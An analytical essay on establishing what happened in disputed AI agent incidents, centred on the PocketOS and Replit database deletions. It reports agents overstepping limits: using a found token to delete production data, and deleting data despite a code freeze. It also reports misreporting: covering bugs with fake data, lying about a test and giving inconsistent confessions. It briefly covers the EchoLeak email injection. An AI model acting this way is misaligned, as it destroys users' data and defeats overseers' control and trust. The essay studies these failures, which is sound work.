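# Establishing what actually happened in disputed AI agent incidents

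## What an AI agent incident is and what people dispute about it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take many steps, such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as any event in which the use of such an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. Examples include an agent deleting a company's database or forwarding private mail to an attacker.

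Few people see an incident as it happens. The public learns about it from a post by a person affected, a company statement, a news story with unnamed sources, or text that the agent produced about its own conduct. The earliest public account is the first report. A finding is an investigator's stated conclusion about what happened or why, with the evidence for it, and it comes later, if at all. It is hard to get from a first report to a finding because several organisations each hold part of the evidence, and because people who argue about an incident are often arguing about different questions.

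An event can be called an AI incident without proof that it happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt. A database entry may therefore show only that somebody made a claim, and an event listed in one register may not count as an incident in another.

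### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model generates text, which affects the world only through the other parts. Tools are the programs and services the model can use, such as a command line, a mailbox or a company's expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach there. The same agent can access different data and do different damage on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

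The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and permissions. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, describes it as the layer that turns a model's output into actions and keeps track of the work between steps. The report cites WildClawBench, a test that runs the same tasks in different harnesses, to show that the harness can change the result. The sentence "the AI deleted the files" therefore doesn't specify whether the model or the harness went wrong.

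Permissions come in two layers. The first is the set of rules in the harness. In Anthropic's products, for example, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that the agent reads a calendar freely but has to wait for a click before it sends an invitation. The second layer, outside the harness, is the access rights of the account or key that the agent uses. A dispute at Amazon concerned this second layer. After news reports linked an outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, a spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts, but that an engineer had used "a role with broader permissions than expected" (a role is a bundle of access rights in cloud computing).

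### One action and the records it leaves

Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows, and the same loop applies to the receipts task.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the permissions and the environment, and finally the employee's request. The prompt is the first record, and it shows what the model received, which can be much more than the employee remembers typing.

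The harness sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on the developer's servers. The model returns a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers, and a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as submit a hotel bill for a given amount. Both are records of what the model produced. The tool call has no effect outside the agent until the harness carries it out.

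The harness checks the permissions before it runs a call. Either the employee approves the call or a rule lets it through. A well-kept record shows which, so an investigator can look there later to find out whether a human agreed to the action.

The harness then runs the call, which sends a request to the expense software. The software's server can record the time, account and content of the request in a log, a record made automatically. If the agent uses the employee's login, the log will probably show the employee's name and give no sign that software made the request. The harness adds the server's response to the history and queries the model again. In Anthropic's example, the expense software flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap, and the agent asks whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user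 instead of another tool call. In Codex, a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the loop ends.

The transcript is the recorded sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The effect is what the agent changed outside the transcript, in this case the entries that now exist in the expense software. Bolin similarly notes that a programming agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, not its closing message. If the closing message reports six submitted receipts and the software holds five, the software is the better evidence of what the agent achieved. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. They also ask for records that aren't tied to any single action, such as the exact model version, its settings and a log of recent changes to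 the system, because investigators may need to run the agent again under the same conditions.

### Who holds the evidence

Different parties hold these records. In the receipts example, the employer is the deploying company, the maker of the expense software is the tool vendor, and whoever hosts the servers is the infrastructure provider.

| Holder | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the approvals, sometimes a local transcript | The model's full reasoning |
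| Deploying company | Harness settings, access rights, logs of its own systems | Details of the model's training |
| Model developer | Prompts and outputs for a limited time, model versions, training records | The state of the customer's systems |
| Tool vendor | Requests received, with time and account | The instructions behind a request |
| Infrastructure provider | Server and network logs, sometimes backups | The conversation with the agent |
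| Affected third party | The damage, its own logs, whatever is public | Almost everything on the agent's side |

No one holds all the evidence of an incident, partly because different organisations do different parts of the work. Signs of an incident can lie with partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of downstream applications, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see them all. The other reason is the choices made about what to store, for how long and in what form.

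Records of an incident may be deleted before anyone investigates it. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps a readable transcript on the user's own machine for 30 days by default, and Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial customers is also 30 days. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Either company may hold some data longer, for instance where the law requires it, but an investigator who arrives two months later may find that these copies are gone. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement have chosen, usually for good privacy reasons, not to leave such a copy with the developer at all.

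Encryption also splits the evidence. When Codex continues a task, the user's side holds a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block containing the rest, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Bolin explains that for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. Reading the block therefore requires both the customer's copy and OpenAI's key.

Long tasks add a further gap because a model can take in only so much text at once. The harness eventually replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step engineers call compaction, and the model then works from that substitute. In Codex, the substitute includes another encrypted item, so even a user who saved the entire original history cannot see exactly what the model worked from afterwards. Liu recommends that institutions keep these substitutes as separate records.

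Access also depends on which plan a customer pays for. OpenAI offers a service for obtaining logs and metadata from an organisation's ChatGPT workspace, but only to Enterprise and Edu customers.

The affected third party has the least evidence to work with. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for the Python library Matplotlib. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* series used public records on the code-hosting site GitHub to reconstruct a 59-hour stretch of activity, day and night, around the attack. This was good evidence that a machine was at work, but it could not show what instructions the machine had. Shambaugh recounts in a later post on The Shamblog that the anonymous operator came forward and turned out to have switched between models from several providers, so no single company had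 a full record of the agent's activity either.

### Five kinds of dispute

Because the evidence is fragmented, people can disagree about whether an event happened, what the system did, whether an agent or a human initiated the event, why it happened, and how much harm followed. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one does not answer the others.

A well-known story from 2023 described an event that never happened. In May of that year, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy missile sites and a human gave the final go-ahead. In his account, training had favoured destroying the sites, so the drone "killed" the operator who held it back. After it was trained not to do that, it attacked the communication tower instead. The Society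 published the story among its conference highlights, social media users shared it, and news outlets such as TWZ covered it. On 2 June the Society added a note that Hamilton had admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

Every version went back to that one talk. Sources are independent if they do not draw on one another or on a common origin. This story had no independent sources, so the many retellings added no evidence. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, and Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The British fact-checker Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), said it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners might have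 run, and concluded that no evidence showed the event had occurred as first described. Full Fact's wording is sounder, because a denial by an organisation with its reputation at stake proves little by itself. The stronger reason to drop the story is that its only source took it back. Hamilton also said that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, which may be true but has no bearing on whether it happened.

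The Kiro outage is an example of a dispute about what the system did. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported that Kiro had pushed code to live systems and caused an incident in December 2025. In its published reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and did not describe any action by Kiro.

The open question in the MJ Rathbun case was whether an agent or a human initiated the attack. Shambaugh put the probability that the agent wrote it without direction at 75%, that the agent's operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that there was no agent and a human wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand at 5%.

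People can agree on what happened in an incident and still dispute why. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a malicious email make the system disclose confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would explain it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. These are different faults that could need different repairs, and distinguishing them would require the logs and the model's reasoning.

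Disagreement over the amount of harm is sometimes smaller than it looks. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report that the Kiro interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called the interruption brief and "extremely limited", saying it affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. A 13-hour outage is hard to call brief, but the rest of Amazon's description is about how widely the outage spread, so it doesn't conflict with the reported duration.

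Who is responsible is a separate matter. GeekWire noted that news coverage of the Kiro outage treated it as a case about who or what should be held responsible when an agent goes wrong. Amazon's statement attributes the interruption to "user error" and "not AI", which combines a claim about the cause with a judgment about blame. The role may have been too broad and Kiro may also have made the damaging change, but neither fact would decide whether the engineer, the people who set up the role or Kiro's designers are responsible. Amazon adds that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That may be true, but to test it, an investigator would want to know what Kiro did with the role and whether an engineer doing the same job by hand would have done the same. Amazon has published no records that show this.

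### From first report to finding

Investigators usually start with the first report, such as a social media post about an event like the deletion at the software company PocketOS, and ask what its author was in a position to know. The report often circulates with an after-the-fact explanation, which is what the agent said about its conduct when someone asked it later. Investigators then look for logs and transcripts from the time of the event and compare them with what the companies say. If the companies release little, traces that the agent left in public may fill some of the gaps. Anyone with the transcripts can search them and rerun the model from a saved point to see how often it acts the same way. Outside researchers occasionally get to do this inside the company.

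Public institutions can take a case further. Aviation and other industries have accident investigation bodies, which establish causes to prevent further accidents and do not assign legal blame. Regulators and courts can compel a company to report or hand over records. Incident databases keep the results, and standards for wording findings help readers see how firmly the evidence supports them. A case can also stall long before any of this happens. Amazon produced an internal report on the Kiro outage, according to TechRadar, but never made it public.

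## Testing a first report on social media

On Saturday 25 April 2026, Jer Crane published a long post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane is the founder of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and customer records. He wrote that on the previous afternoon Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, and the backups. He said the deletion took nine seconds. By the following Wednesday the post had more than 6.8 million views, according to the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

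In Crane's account, the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a set of login details failed to match. It decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do that, it needed a token, which works like a password, for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the service. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the production data. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers waited at the counter for cars.

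The post mixes what Crane saw with what he worked out, what the agent told him, and complaints about two suppliers. Some of it has held up well, but some was out of date within two days. Historians have long used source criticism on documents like this, checking where an account comes from and what its author could know.

### Checking the document

*Introduction to the Study of History*, a manual by Langlois and Seignobos first published in French in 1898, divides source criticism into external and internal criticism. External criticism examines whether the document's text is intact, who wrote it and when, and which other documents it draws on. Internal criticism examines what the document asserts. External criticism comes first because there is little point in judging an author's honesty before establishing that they wrote the text.

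Crane clearly wrote the post, because he later repeated the story in interviews under his own name. Its wording is also well established, because a copy on the text-sharing site Rentry, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, matches other saved copies on the token, the request and the backups. News stories are less reliable for exact quotations. Leib, for example, joins sentences from different parts of the agent's reply to Crane into one continuous quotation without marking the gap.

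Three details in Crane's account point to Friday 24 April as the date of the incident. Crane wrote "yesterday afternoon", mentioned that it was Saturday, and called 23 April the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date.

Posts on social media can change or vanish. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations (2020) is a guide to preserving and checking such material, written by the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. Under the protocol, investigators should save the whole page, with its web address, the time of capture and the name of whoever captured it. They should also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and then examine the source, the technical traces in the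 file and the content separately. A matching hash shows that the saved post hasn't changed since it was captured, but not that the post was true.

Many first reports rest on screenshots. A screenshot of an agent's reply cannot establish by itself that the agent wrote it, what the user had asked, or which model was running. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser before taking the screenshot, and cropping can remove the instruction that came just before the reply.

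A first report on social media is valuable mainly for details that somebody else can check, such as a time, an account name or an identification number. Crane's post included, in plain text, the request that deleted the data, with the first eight characters of the volume's ID. Railway could look that up in its own records, which it could not have done with a vague complaint that "the AI wiped everything".

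ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* describes a later recorded conversation in which Crane opened the agent's rules file, the session log, the file that had held the token, and Railway's record of the deletion on his own screen. Faking a walk through several live accounts is much harder than faking a still image, and the deletion record comes from Railway's system, which Crane does not control. But he chose what to open, and viewers cannot search the parts of the log he scrolled past. ServiceNow also has an interest here, because it sells a product for controlling AI agents, and its article concludes that the model "didn't fail" and that everything around it did.

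### Checking what the author could know

Langlois and Seignobos insist that internal criticism must be done one statement at a time, because the same author can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. For each statement, the critic first works out what the author meant. The critic then looks for reasons to doubt the author's good faith, such as money, vanity or loyalty to a side, and then for reasons to doubt the author's accuracy. Even an honest author may have been badly placed to see the event, or may be reporting something nobody could observe directly, such as another person's motive.

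Crane had several interests when he wrote his post. He wanted his data back, had contacted lawyers, invited reporters to get in touch, and urged Railway's customers to reconsider using it. He also said almost nothing about his own part. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes a franker reply he gave a critic a few days later: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." People seldom invent admissions that hurt them, so this is among the more believable things he said. His motives don't make the rest of the post false. He was accusing a named company of a specific fault in its product, and Railway could have quickly refuted an invented accusation.

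What Crane could see matters more here than his motives. He could see that his data was missing, that he had no recent backup to restore, and that Railway's staff had no answer for him. He wrongly inferred from this that three months of reservations were "gone", but he could not have known otherwise from what he could see. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article on Railway's blog, that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the user interface.

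Crane's reading of Railway's silence had the same problem. After more than 30 hours without an answer, he offered two explanations: Railway knew that recovery was impossible and was working out how to tell him, or it had no means of recovery and was hurriedly building one. Both were wrong, by Railway's account. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports the explanation of a Railway spokesperson, Sarah Bedell, that a support engineer had thought someone was already working on the ticket. Nobody outside the company has checked this, but it is an ordinary mistake that Crane had not considered.

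The post also seems inconsistent about how Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded. Crane wrote that he notified Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes, and that Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Later in the post, he complained that Cooper had not responded publicly. Both can be true only if the reply was private or Crane didn't count it as a proper response. After he got his data back, Crane said that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he notified Cooper within ten minutes. These discrepancies don't affect whether the database was deleted, but they are a reason to distrust the post on who knew what and when.

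Historians also separate accounts of an event from what the event left behind. The German historian Ernst Bernheim, in his *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode* (1889), called these tradition and remains. Bloch (1949), in *Apologie pour l’histoire ou Métier d’historien*, valued the evidence of "witnesses in spite of themselves", documents not written to inform posterity. For example, the Napoleonic general Marbot described in his memoirs a heroic night crossing of the Danube in May 1809, but he did not mention this supposed feat when he applied for promotion a few weeks after it. Crane's post is tradition because it was written for an audience and with a purpose. The session log and Railway's record of the deletion are remains, which is why ServiceNow's recorded conversation added more to the case than a week of news coverage had.

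Intelligence services record judgments of this kind with the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter and a number. British naval intelligence developed the code around the Second World War, and NATO countries still use it. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The number rates the claim from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. Analysts are supposed to choose the two separately, so that their trust in a source, or lack of it, doesn't determine how they rate its claim.

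On the day of the post, most readers had no track record for Crane, so his reliability rated an F. His claim that a request to the API had deleted the volume started at perhaps 3, possibly true, and rose to 1 when Railway confirmed it. Railway deserves a good letter for reliability on how its own API works. But Abdelwahab also wrote that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database", which Railway's servers could not show. They received a valid request with a valid token, and he says the API treated it like a request from any automated script. His information about the agent's instructions almost certainly came from Crane, so that statement also belongs at 3, however reliable Railway is on other subjects.

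### Copies and independent reports

Within days, dozens of outlets had carried the story. We can use the odds form of Bayes' rule to work out how much support, if any, each one adds. The odds that a claim is true after a report arrives are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose that a claim starts at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that a report of this type is three times likelier if the claim is true. One report moves the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If a second report comes from someone who found out separately, the odds become 9 to 4, about 69%. Five independent reports multiply the odds by three five times:

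1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/4

This is a probability of about 98%. Suppose instead that one person reported the event and four outlets copied the report without checking it. The outlets would copy the report whether it was true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The probability after all five reports is 43%, the same as after the first.

Real cases fall between these extremes. A reporter who calls the company before publishing may drop a false story, so a published version is slightly better evidence than a bare copy. A report can also multiply the odds by much more than three, and one reluctant admission can outweigh a page of search results. Railway, for example, admitted that its API let anyone destroy a customer's data without an undo, though it had good reason to deny this. If we assume for illustration that such an admission is 20 times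 more likely when the claim is true, it raises the odds from 3:4 to 60:4, a probability of about 94%.

To use the arithmetic, an investigator has to find out which accounts derive from which. Bloch pointed out that closely matching wording is suspicious, because two people who saw the same event do not describe it in identical sentences. Shared oddities are the best clue. Abdelwahab's article prints the fatal request with "[token]" in place of the password and the volume's ID cut off after eight characters, exactly as in Crane's post. Railway evidently copied the request from the post, and Abdelwahab introduces it as the command at the centre of the post. His next statement, that the request was authenticated and that Railway's API carried it out, is independent of the post.

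Three outlets contacted Railway, but the confirmations they received also had a common origin in one prepared statement. Cooper told ABC News, "We take data very, VERY seriously," and Live Science received the same sentence by email. Bedell's statement to Chandler shares a long passage with Cooper's about a "rogue customer AI" and a "legacy endpoint".

The news stories also draw on earlier accounts. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) draws on Crane's post and on reports by Mashable Southeast Asia and Tom's Hardware. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) is ABC's article on a local station's site. Crane and Railway are independent sources for the claim that an API request deleted PocketOS's volume, but Crane is the only source for the claim that the agent acted without being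 asked, however many outlets repeat it.

### Errors that entered in the retelling

News stories that repeat a first report add mistakes without adding support. Cursor was then a product of Anysphere and could run models from several developers. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) said that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic". On the same day, Leib at ABC called it "Railway's AI code editor Cursor" and described Railway's new safeguards as ones that Cursor now uses. These mistakes matter in a dispute over which company was at fault. A reader of Tech.co would hold Anthropic responsible for the harness's design, and a reader of ABC would think Railway had supplied both the agent and the servers.

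Accounts of what was deleted also changed. Crane reported the loss of a database. The Guardian's headline, *Claude AI agent’s confession after deleting a firm’s entire database*, correctly refers to a database, but the line below it refers to "swaths of code". The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the agent had deleted PocketOS's "production code". ServiceNow went further, writing that the agent had destroyed the company's "production infrastructure". The difference between losing code and losing data matters because programmers normally keep copies of their code in several places, while a customer's recent booking may exist only in the database.

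Leib also misdates the recovery announcement, calling the Sunday on which Crane made it "the day after the initial incident". It was the day after the post and two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows the announcement dated 27 April, a Monday. The two outlets could both be right about the day of the announcement, since a post made on a Sunday evening in America carries Monday's date in Europe. The Berkeley Protocol's advice to record the time of capture helps with such discrepancies, provided that the investigator also notes the time zone.

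The most widely repeated error was the "30-hour outage". Crane's subtitle promised "a 30-hour timeline", and he wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. In the same post he said that PocketOS had restored the old backup and that customers were "operational, with significant data gaps". The 30 hours was how long he had been waiting for an answer, and he didn't say how long the service was down. Tech.co reported a "30-hour outage", and IBTimes UK said systems were offline "for more than 30 hours". The outage also appears in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Leib's phrase, that the agent threw the business "into chaos for 30 hours", is closer to what Crane wrote, though the chaos evidently lasted longer.

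News of the recovery spread more slowly than the first report. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. On Tuesday 28 April, ForkLog's *AI Agent Cursor Deletes Startup’s Database in Nine Seconds* still described the deletion as "leaving no possibility for recovery". On 4 May, Chandler wrote that PocketOS had eventually restored its database from a three-month-old backup, in an article that also quotes Bedell saying that Railway had "restored the users data". Both of these statements were true, because PocketOS used the old backup to get customers working again on Saturday and Railway's recovery replaced it on Sunday. Live Science handled the change better by adding Railway's confirmation and a note that it had updated the story.

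### The claims one by one

The table sets out the main claims, including one that Crane never made.

| Claim | Who could know | Evidence shown | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One API request deleted the production volume | Crane; Railway, from its own records | The request, in Crane's post; Abdelwahab's account; the deletion record on video | Confirmed by both sides |
| It took nine seconds | Anyone with the timestamps | Crane's post gives no timestamps | Crane's figure alone |
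| The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 | Crane, Cursor, Anthropic | The session log, on video | Probable; Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Crane; anyone with the full transcript | The same log | Depends on Crane |
| The token was for managing web domains but could delete volumes | Crane for its purpose, Railway for its powers | Abdelwahab says it covered the whole account | Powers confirmed; purpose on Crane's word |
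| Railway's API had no confirmation step | Railway and its customers | Abdelwahab says deletion was immediate, with no undo | Confirmed; Railway has since added a 48-hour delay |
| The backups went with the volume | Railway | Railway's documentation | Right about the customer's own backups; a separate copy survived |
| Three months of data were lost | Railway; Crane once he had the data back | The restored database | True for about two days, then reversed |
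| PocketOS had a 30-hour outage | Crane and his customers | None | A misreading of Crane's post |

The nine-second figure appears in several headlines, but Crane did not explain what it measures. It could be the time Railway took to carry out the request, or the time from when the agent found the token to when the deletion finished. Abdelwahab doesn't mention it. Nothing important depends on the number, which may be why nobody seems to have asked about it.

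The recovery is much better supported. When Crane first announced it, he was passing on a private message from Cooper, so there was still only one source. By the time of his later statements, he could check his own database, and he had good reason to complain if anything was missing. It is less clear how complete the recovery was. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware wrote "apparently in full", and PC Gamer wrote that Railway had recovered "a more recent backup", which would lack anything customers entered between that backup and the deletion. Neither Crane nor Railway has said when the restored copy was made.

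### Crane's case against the vendors

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for the deletion, and thought Railway's share was arguably worse. He left the model's own responsibility for a later article, but stressed that he had paid for Anthropic's flagship, "the best model the industry sells", so that nobody could blame a cheap one. Chandler notes that Opus 4.6 had stopped being the flagship in mid-April. Crane's point still holds, because Opus 4.6 had been the company's best model until about a week earlier.

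Crane cited Cursor's own marketing against it. The documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop an agent from altering or destroying production systems, and Cursor's blog recommends human approval for privileged operations. He also cited earlier complaints, including one from December 2025, when a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode that is supposed to keep the agent from making changes. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent went on running commands. Most of the other cases on his list are also first reports by users, and they need the same tests as his. Even if they are all accurate, they show only that Cursor's safeguards had failed before, which is not evidence that the same fault occurred at PocketOS.

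To judge the complaint, an investigator would need to know Crane's settings, especially whether he had allowed the agent to run commands without approval. Crane wrote that the project had explicit safety rules. The agent's "confession", which is doubtful evidence, quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. A request to delete a disk at Railway is not a git command. ServiceNow, which had seen the rules file, describes a broader ban on destructive commands. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but at the end of April Tom's Hardware had seen no comment from either company.

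Railway replied and agreed with Crane on several points. Its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted immediately. A reply to the customer sungkhum in the company's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* gives the same explanation and says that both routes now have the delay. The delay is probably a better remedy than the confirmation step that Crane complained was missing. An agent that has decided to delete something can also confirm the deletion, as Crane recognised when he asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. With a delay, customers can still undo the deletion if nobody notices the mistake until the next morning.

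The documents support Crane on backups. Railway's *Backups* page lists the caveat that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", so a customer who relied on those backups had no protection against this kind of deletion. The off-site copies saved PocketOS, but customers cannot count on them for every accident. Another Railway user, who had erased data with a command inside the database, asked for the same rescue in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that the two scenarios were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, for which Railway keeps a safeguard, in this case a snapshot.

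The argument about tokens is more evenly balanced. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. He was wrong about this, because, as Abdelwahab replied, customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, so a token for staging need not reach production. But these limits only control where a token works. Apart from a separate login scheme for outside apps, Abdelwahab describes no way to restrict a token to one kind of action, such as managing domains, which is all Crane says he wanted his token for. Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's setup screens made the broadest token the easiest to create.

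Crane also said that a service Railway had promoted on 23 April used the same unsafe permissions. The service connects AI agents to customers' accounts through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to Abdelwahab, it uses short-lived tokens, can access only the projects the customer selects and offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That conclusion is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool. But the service was not involved in the deletion, because the agent called the API directly.

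The two sides still differ over how the agent got the token. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions, which suggests PocketOS handed it over. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent found the token on the user's machine, and Crane says the same. Leaving a powerful token where an agent can read it is careless, but it is a different mistake from giving the agent the token to use. The session log should show which mistake PocketOS made.

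## The agent's own account as evidence

Live Science and the Guardian both put the PocketOS agent's "confession" in their headlines. A person's confession is useful evidence because people remember what they did and seldom admit to harm they didn't cause. An AI agent loses nothing by admitting fault, and it may write the admission without drawing on anything like a memory. How far investigators can rely on the agent's account depends mainly on when the agent wrote it and what prompted it.

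An agent writes about its own conduct at three points. Before it acts, it writes a chain of thought. During a task or at its end, it writes status reports to the user, for instance that it has submitted six receipts or that a program passes its tests. Later, it writes explanations when somebody asks about its conduct, usually because something has gone wrong.

### How a model produces an explanation

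Suppose an agent has deleted a file and its user asks why. The harness adds the question to the transcript and sends the text to the model. The model calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Training has steered the model towards answers that people find helpful and believable. The model generates an explanation that fits the transcript's record of the deletion, which the user could also read. It doesn't replay the calculation that led to the deletion or look up a stored reason for it.

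The model may see less of the record than the user does. Some harnesses omit earlier reasoning from the text they send back to the model, and compaction replaces old steps with a summary. If the operator has switched models since the incident, the new model will explain the old one's actions in the first person.

When a model rereads a transcript, it forms internal representations of the text, and these could hold traces of the calculation that led to the action. But the model's answer may not draw on them, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether it does.

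The user's question is part of the text that the model continues, so its tone affects the answer. Asking for an explanation of an action tends to produce a defence of it. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a test in which older models explained another program's demonstrably wrong actions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 such actions, and Gemini justified 19, though 20 cases are too few to rank the models.

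Models tend to express remorse when told they were wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which answer a teenager had written, then explained their guesses after being told the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations. It opened 108 of 114 by thanking the user, and 68 contained some form of the word "stereotype". It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The model had no chance to learn from its explanations because each session started afresh, but the result shows that a contrite tone is no sign of good judgment.

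### The Replit deletion

The best-known confession before PocketOS came from Replit, a website where people build software by describing what they want (vibe coding). Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, began writing about Replit on 12 July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts by date. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports and had lied about a unit test, which checks one small part of a program. He then found that his database was gone.

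Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and the project's instruction file barred further changes without his explicit permission. According to SaaStr's later account, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register quotes him on the eleven warnings just after describing a different fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people, which makes it less clear what the warnings forbade. The freeze existed only as text in the prompt. According to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and the same database was used for both development and live operation.

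The agent's story changed during the conversation. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces an early message in which the agent said the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin's last login. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission" during the freeze. His question already included the act, its extent, the lack of permission and the broken rule. The agent answered yes, listed its violations, and said it had lost data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Asked to rate the severity of what it had done, it answered 95 out of 100. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke notes that Lemkin also had the agent write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff, and argues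 that forcing a model to admit mistakes is a bad idea.

The agent's confession isn't fully consistent. The agent wrote that it "panicked" when it saw an empty database and ran a command that makes a database's structure match the code. It said it had thought the command was safe because the database tool reported "No changes detected". If the database already looked empty and the tool found nothing to change, this command may not have been what emptied it. An earlier command could have emptied it, or the agent could have described the events in the wrong order. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "deleted data from the production database", but he did not identify the command in his post. SaaStr's account repeats that the agent "panicked" as if this were an established cause.

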